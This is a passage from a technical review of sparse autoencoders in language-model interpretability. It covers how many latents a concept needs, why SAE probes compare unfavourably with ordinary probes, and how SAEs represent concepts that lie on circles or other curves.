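The same problem affects an example of splitting from their ConSDL method. A "golden retriever" latent at 4x corresponds to six latents at 16x, for features such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. The higher L0 may have encouraged this, since it lets several of them fire on one picture. The six also overlap more than the animal latents in the arithmetic above. Any two of them both fire on 32% to 50% of the pictures on which at least one fires. If the two fire equally often, each shares between about half and two-thirds of its pictures with the other. One of the six might therefore still detect retrievers fairly well.

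L0, the number of latents active on each token, can affect probes even when width is fixed. In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 and 32,768 latents and varied L0. Among the settings from 40 to 320, 320 gave the best results on the 113 tasks at both widths. On 36 tasks from SAEBench, it was among the best settings but not always the best. A higher L0 probably helps because a low L0 increases absorption, so general latents more often fail to activate when their concept is present.

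Kantamneni and colleagues name a specific number of latents for only one task, identifying politicians among historical figures. They wanted to know why SAE probes did badly on altered test data, which for this group of tasks meant changed names or cartoon characters. They took the eight top-ranked latents from the 131,000-latent SAE and asked OpenAI's o1 model to order them by the relevance of their descriptions. They then fitted probes to the first latent, the first two, and so on up to all eight.

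On the "living room" task and another that asks whether a sentence answers a question, one latent did better than eight, by 0.024 and 0.052 AUC. The extra latents had apparently picked up accidents of the training data. For politicians, the probe with all eight did best, and Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the task requires eight latents. (One sentence in the paper gives the change of 0.077 AUC as a gain from using fewer latents, but the conclusion and the appendix treat it as a loss.)

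Eight latents was the largest number tested, so more might have done better. o1 ordered the latents by description rather than performance, so a better choice might have achieved the same result with fewer. The result is decent evidence that one latent does not cover "politician" in this SAE, but it does not show that eight is the minimum.

### SAE probes against ordinary probes

Kantamneni and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether SAE probes are useful to someone who could simply train a probe on the raw activations. For each task, they compared five ordinary methods, from logistic regression to a small neural network, picked the one with the best AUC on validation data, and measured its AUC on separate test data. They then repeated this with SAE probes with 16 or 128 latents added to the options.

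The practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no overall benefit when training examples were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other. In direct comparisons, logistic regression did better than SAE probes when many training labels were wrong, and on most of eight test sets that differed from the training data. Results were similar on Llama 3.1 8B, where all but the last comparison were repeated.

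Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. They gave the probe each latent's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this change helps. SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets when they used last-token values, and on 19.6% when they used highest values. But an ordinary probe can also use the whole text if it learns how much weight to give each token. When the comparison included ordinary probes of this kind, SAE probes won on 8.7% of datasets.

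SAE probes showed an advantage on data with wrong labels. One latent in the widest SAE fires on ungrammatical text, and it often fired on sentences that a standard grammar dataset labels as correct. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the dataset's labels. On those examples, the single latent matched the vote most often, followed by a 128-latent probe and then logistic regression on the raw activations. A plausible reason is that a probe with more parameters can learn the labellers' mistakes. On a test set that included all kinds of examples, the three probes had about the same accuracy, and logistic regression could also find mislabelled sentences.

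Newer SAEs have not clearly answered the objections raised in the 113-task study, although Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues write that improved SAEs, including their own, have done so. Their design first applies a learned linear transformation to the activations, then uses the same directions to select latents and to reconstruct. Their SAEs clearly beat earlier ones on the SAEBench tasks, but only marginally on the 113 tasks. They also report beating raw activations on SAEBench, but they limited the probes on raw activations to a few coordinates, as many as the SAE probe had latents. This comparison is a fair test of how concentrated the information is, but it doesn't show that an SAE probe can beat a linear probe that can use every coordinate, which is what the 113-task study tested.

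Peng and colleagues reply in their position paper that these tests evaluate SAEs on the wrong task. In detection, the researcher names the concept in advance. They think SAEs are most useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for, such as when studying what makes people click on a headline. A researcher can't use an ordinary probe for this, because it needs labels for a concept already chosen. An SAE provides thousands of candidate concepts, and the researcher can check which of them predict clicks.

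An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, and they attribute the poor results on known concepts to this loss. But losing information doesn't necessarily make a probe worse. Clipping negative values, as an SAE encoder does, can make concepts easier to read, as with the two features stored in one dimension. The 113 tasks suggest that for Gemma 2 9B, clipping seldom helps in this way, or seldom helps enough to make up for what the SAE leaves out.

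The reply is convincing about where SAEs have a comparative advantage, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge some newer positive results on known concepts. But it doesn't establish how many latents a known concept takes or whether a wider SAE changes that number. The number also matters for discovery. If headlines about animals attract clicks and the SAE has only separate latents for dogs, cats and twenty other kinds, each latent is active on fewer headlines and correlates more weakly with clicks than a single "animal" latent would. A researcher who tests latents one at a time could miss the general concept, or report that only dogs matter.

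## Concepts that occupy a curve or a plane instead of one direction

A concept can also need many latents because the network does not store it along a single direction. The formula for how splitting raises the number of latents assumes that all the narrower latents share a direction v. Days of the week lie near a circle, and years and temperatures lie along curves, so no single v covers all their values.

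Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, and the concept direction points from the centre to Monday. Monday then scores 1 along that direction, Tuesday and Sunday score 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday score −0.22, and Thursday and Friday score −0.90. Tilting the direction slightly towards Tuesday gives every day its own score, but Sunday's score then falls between Tuesday's and Wednesday's.

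Engels et al. (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent days of the week and months of the year in circles. They also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday. They moved the activation on "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day.

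### The dimension of a curve and of the space around it

A curve's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, which is always one. Its subspace dimension is the number of perpendicular directions needed to contain it, which is two for a circle and three for a helix. A sparse autoencoder needs at least as many decoder directions as the subspace dimension to reconstruct the whole curve.

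In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in text of fixed width. The model's activations encode the number of characters since the last line break. The researchers averaged these activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six principal components captured 95% of the variance between the averages. Replacing only this six-dimensional part of the activations changed where the model broke the line.

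A linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, but a probe can score that high even when the values lie on a curve. For example, if points are spread evenly along a half circle, the best linear readout predicts their position with an R² of 0.986, although 16% of their variance lies outside the readout's direction. A successful probe therefore shows that one direction is enough to read the value, but not that the network stores it only along that direction.

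Ten latents represented the character count, each firing over its own range, with two or three active at a time. They came from a crosscoder with 10 million latents, which is similar to an SAE but covers several layers at once. Gurnee and colleagues report the same family of latents in dictionaries of different sizes, although some latents also split according to the text's line width. This suggests that most of the ten latents arise because the character count lies on a curve, and few because of the dictionary's width.

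### Capture, shattering and dilution

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, by Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, distinguishes three ways for an SAE to represent a curved concept. In capture, a small fixed group of latents reconstructs every point. Let k be the subspace dimension of the shape (not the number of active latents, as in TopK). An SAE captures the shape at precision ε if some group S of at most k latents satisfies

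$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in S} z_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every point } x \text{ on the shape}$$

where d_i is the decoder direction of latent i and z_i(x) is its value.

The other two, shattering and dilution, are forms of tiling. In shattering, each latent fires on its own stretch of the curve, and almost no two fire together. In dilution, several latents fire at each point, neighbouring points share many of them, and no small group covers the whole curve. The total number of latents is often around ten times the subspace dimension.

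The number of latents needed to detect, steer towards or reconstruct a concept depends on how the SAE represents it. If the SAE splits the weekday circle into seven latents, one is enough to detect Tuesday or steer towards it, but reconstructing the whole circle takes several. If it represents the circle with a few shared axes, those latents reconstruct every day, but detecting Tuesday means reading their values together.

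Bhalla and colleagues also prove a theorem about when capture is possible. Suppose that k decoder directions exactly span the subspace containing the shape. Let μ be the dictionary's coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two of its decoder directions. If

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

and the SAE's reconstruction error on the shape is at most λ, then an ideal sparse encoder captures the shape with an error no larger than a constant times λ.

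| Shape | Intrinsic dimension | Subspace dimension k | Coherence must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single direction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circle | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Helix | 1 | 3 | 1/5 |
| Surface of a sphere | 2 | 3 | 1/5 |
| Character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1 | about 6 | 1/11 |

For a single direction, the coherence condition rules out only pairs of latents that point in exactly the same or opposite directions. The theorem also assumes that some decoder direction lies along the concept direction, which is a more demanding condition. It doesn't establish when training will produce such a decoder direction, and either splitting or hedging can prevent it.

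In two or more dimensions, the coherence condition is also hard to meet, because one pair of similar latents anywhere in the dictionary can violate it. Choi and colleagues counted duplicates with cosines above 0.6, and a single such pair exceeds the limit even for a circle. Adding latents to a dictionary can raise its coherence but never lower it, so the condition is probably harder to meet in wider SAEs.

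The proof also replaces the trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, which can give latents negative weights. An SAE cannot, so it needs at least three latents to cover a circle centred on the origin. Any three directions in a plane include a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 0.5, above the theorem's limit of 1/3, so the theorem does not apply even to the most compact SAE for such a circle.

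However, Engels and colleagues describe the weekday structure as closer to a cone, because the activations also vary in intensity. Three perpendicular latents with positive values can cover a cone if its sides are within 35° of its axis. A few latents can therefore capture some real concepts, but the theorem gives little reason to expect training to produce such latents.

### Tests on artificial shapes and on Llama

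Bhalla and colleagues first tested the framework on artificial activations in 128 dimensions. They used 48 shapes, six variants of each of eight types, including circles, spheres and helices. Each input was the sum of one point from each of four shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents (an expansion factor of 4) and 3 to 25 active latents.

To score capture, they chose the latents whose decoder directions best explained a shape's known contribution, then measured how much of the contribution's variance those latents alone reconstructed. They compared groups with about as many latents as the shape's subspace has dimensions. The score was highest with about four active latents. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared latents. With more, redundant latents fired at each point.

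A peak at four active latents is surprising because four shapes have a combined 10.5 dimensions on average, so reconstructing them exactly should generally take at least ten. With only four, each shape gets about one latent, which is closer to shattering than to capture. Scoring only small groups may favour SAEs that use few latents per shape, even if they reconstruct the whole input less well.

The artificial data also probably contain less superposition than a language model does, since the 48 subspaces have about 126 dimensions in total and 128 are available. The experiment used only one SAE width, so it cannot show whether a wider SAE captures shapes better or tiles them more finely.

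To test a real model, they trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with expansion factors of 8 and 16 and target L0 values from 64 to 256. They collected activations for concepts such as colours, temperatures, ages, years and days, and repeated the scoring. The variance explained rose as they added latents, and levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the dimension of each concept's subspace. They conclude that these SAEs dilute the concepts.

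The published curve averages over concepts and designs, and it does not separate the two widths. The appendix compares 8x and 16x SAEs only on the share of variance they explain across ordinary text. The table shows the pairs with the same design and target L0. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number for each token.

| Design | L0 | Variance explained at 8x | Variance explained at 16x |
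|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| TopK | 128 | 0.861 | 0.848 |
| BatchTopK | 128 | 0.858 | 0.849 |
| JumpReLU | 64 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| JumpReLU | 128 | 0.846 | 0.852 |
| JumpReLU | 256 | 0.867 | 0.879 |
| Matryoshka | 128 | 0.851 | 0.854 |
| Matryoshka | 256 | 0.875 | 0.887 |

Doubling the width slightly improved the JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs and slightly worsened the others. All of them trained on the same 500 million tokens, so the wide TopK SAEs may have needed more data. For their main experiments, Bhalla and colleagues kept only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. According to the figures above, this excludes every 16x TopK and BatchTopK SAE, so even the averaged curve is weak evidence about the effect of width in those designs.

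The test may also overstate how many latents some concepts need. The weekday activations came from prompts that gave a time as well as a day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) used similar prompts on the same model and found that the main direction for clock time was nearly perpendicular (88°) to the plane of the weekday circle. A latent for mornings could therefore help explain variance in the weekday test without representing the day.

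The latents for years were only partly local. Most SAEs had some latents for the last digit of the year, each of which fired on every tenth year, and others for the decade. Ten latents for the last digit and seven for the decade could together identify any of 70 years, so a support size of 17 might reflect a compact code rather than redundancy.

Tiling could also explain some of the instability between dictionaries. When Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different designs, the decoder directions matched poorly, but the latents' activations on a given concept matched well. Two SAEs can therefore divide the same curve differently and still represent the same positions along it.

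### Grouping latents by co-activation

To study such a concept, an analyst has to find all the latents that represent it. Engels and colleagues linked latents whose decoder directions had a high cosine similarity and treated each connected set as a candidate for one concept. This can work when the latents are closely spaced. Seven latents evenly spaced on a circle each have a cosine similarity of 0.62 with their neighbours, so linking neighbours connects all seven. With only four, neighbouring latents are perpendicular and are not linked. A sparse autoencoder can also capture a concept with latents along perpendicular axes, which decoder similarity can miss for the same reason.

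Bhalla and colleagues group latents by when they fire. They record each latent as s_i = 1 if it is active and −1 if it is not, then fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The term h_i accounts for how often latent i fires. The coupling J_ij measures the direct link between latents i and j after controlling for all the others. It is positive if they tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Within a group, capture should produce mostly positive couplings, shattering should produce mostly negative ones, and dilution should produce a mixture. A clustering algorithm then groups latents with strong couplings of either sign.

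They compared this with other measures on the three most relevant latents for each of colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent fires given that another does, separated the concepts most clearly. Decoder cosine and the correlation of activation values did not recover the groups. The test covered only nine latents, which they had already selected using labels.

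Without labels, the method also found groups in an 8x BatchTopK SAE for temperature, colours, political bias and, unexpectedly, measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still consider it a workaround because mixed couplings in diluted concepts make the groups less distinct.

Newer designs build the groups into the SAE. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) introduced the block-sparse featurizer, which divides latents into small blocks. In the version that *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) examines, a TopK rule selects whole blocks instead of individual latents, so a whole colour circle can activate as one unit. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves for a similar design that a block with at least as many dimensions as a feature can represent the whole feature, so a concept would need one block but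 still several decoder directions.

### A test for split directions

Co-activation alone is not enough to tell whether a group of latents represents a curve or a split direction. Latents for "dog" and "cat" also tend not to activate together, because most tokens refer to only one animal.

The answer can also depend on whether the task is to detect a concept or to identify its value. The seven weekday latents in GPT-2 small average out to roughly one shared direction, so they are pieces of a split direction for detecting any mention of a weekday, but they span a plane for identifying which day it is.

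An analyst can combine methods from these studies into a practical test for the second question:

1. Collect activations for many values of the concept, using the same sentence templates for each, and average the activations for each value.
2. Find the principal components of these averages on half the templates, and measure how much variance they explain on the other half. Repeat with shuffled labels to see what noise alone would give.
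3. If several components beat the shuffled baseline, check whether they form one structure or a collection of separate directions.
4. Change only the part of the activation along the best single direction, then change the whole subspace, and compare the effects on the model's answers.

If one component explains nearly all the variance and changing it works as well as changing the whole subspace, the network probably stores the value along one direction. Any extra latents for that direction then probably come from splitting or duplication. If several components matter and form one structure, even a perfect dictionary needs several latents.

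The third step is needed because twenty kinds of animal, each with its own direction, also span many dimensions. Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation separates it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or that never occur together, as dog breeds might be. They call it irreducible if no rotation does either.

One test measures independence by the mutual information between the parts, or how much one part reveals about the other, and takes the lowest value over all rotations. A second test, for parts that never occur together, finds the direction along which the largest share of active points falls within a narrow band around zero. With twenty equally common animals on separate directions, 95% of the points lie exactly at zero along the "dog" direction. For an evenly filled circle, the largest share is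 about 22% when the band extends one-tenth of the typical distance from zero on either side.

Results on real data are rarely this clear. When Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 clusters of GPT-2 latents using both measures, the clusters for days, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th. The measures are therefore useful for finding candidates, but they have no natural cut-off. They are also purely statistical, and Engels and colleagues applied them to only two dimensions at a time.

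*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) presents a more direct way to count dimensions for continuous concepts. The method looks for smooth functions of the concept's value that a linear readout can predict from the activations, with each new function uncorrelated with the earlier ones. An R² above zero on new data shows that the readout has found a real relationship.

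He applied the method to Llama 2 7B, using the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. It found several predictable functions of the date, and the first five could be rotated to roughly separate the decades. Adding vectors along the resulting curve changed the release years the model gave.

The method assumes that the concept's value is independent of everything else in the text, which is rarely exactly true. If disco songs come mostly from the 1970s, a direction for disco can look like part of the curve for release dates. The practical test has the same problem unless the templates and examples balance such differences. The number of values also limits what the test can detect, because seven weekday averages span at most six dimensions however the network represents time.

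Even when a concept's values lie on a curve, the network may not use the points between them. Gupta and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along the weekday circle at an early layer and found that its output changed little near each day but quickly between days. Moving halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted time for an event by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same size along a direction outside the circle's plane, which separates early times from late ones, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

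When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, most activations moved towards the centre along one day's direction, and few landed between the two days. In ordinary web text, the surrounding words scattered the activations widely, but mostly by shifting all seven days together. Once Gupta and colleagues removed that shared shift, the activations formed seven separate clusters.

If this is right, seven latents, one for each day, may describe the network accurately, even though the framework would count them as shattering. The evidence is less clear for other concepts. Weekdays have only seven names, and the model's scores for those names explain part of the step-like pattern. Gupta and colleagues did not test temperature or colour, which vary continuously.

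A concept can also be both multi-dimensional and split. Spanning the subspace for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku takes about six decoder directions, so at most about four of its ten latents could come from splitting or redundancy. An analyst who expected a single direction would wrongly attribute nine of the ten to those causes.
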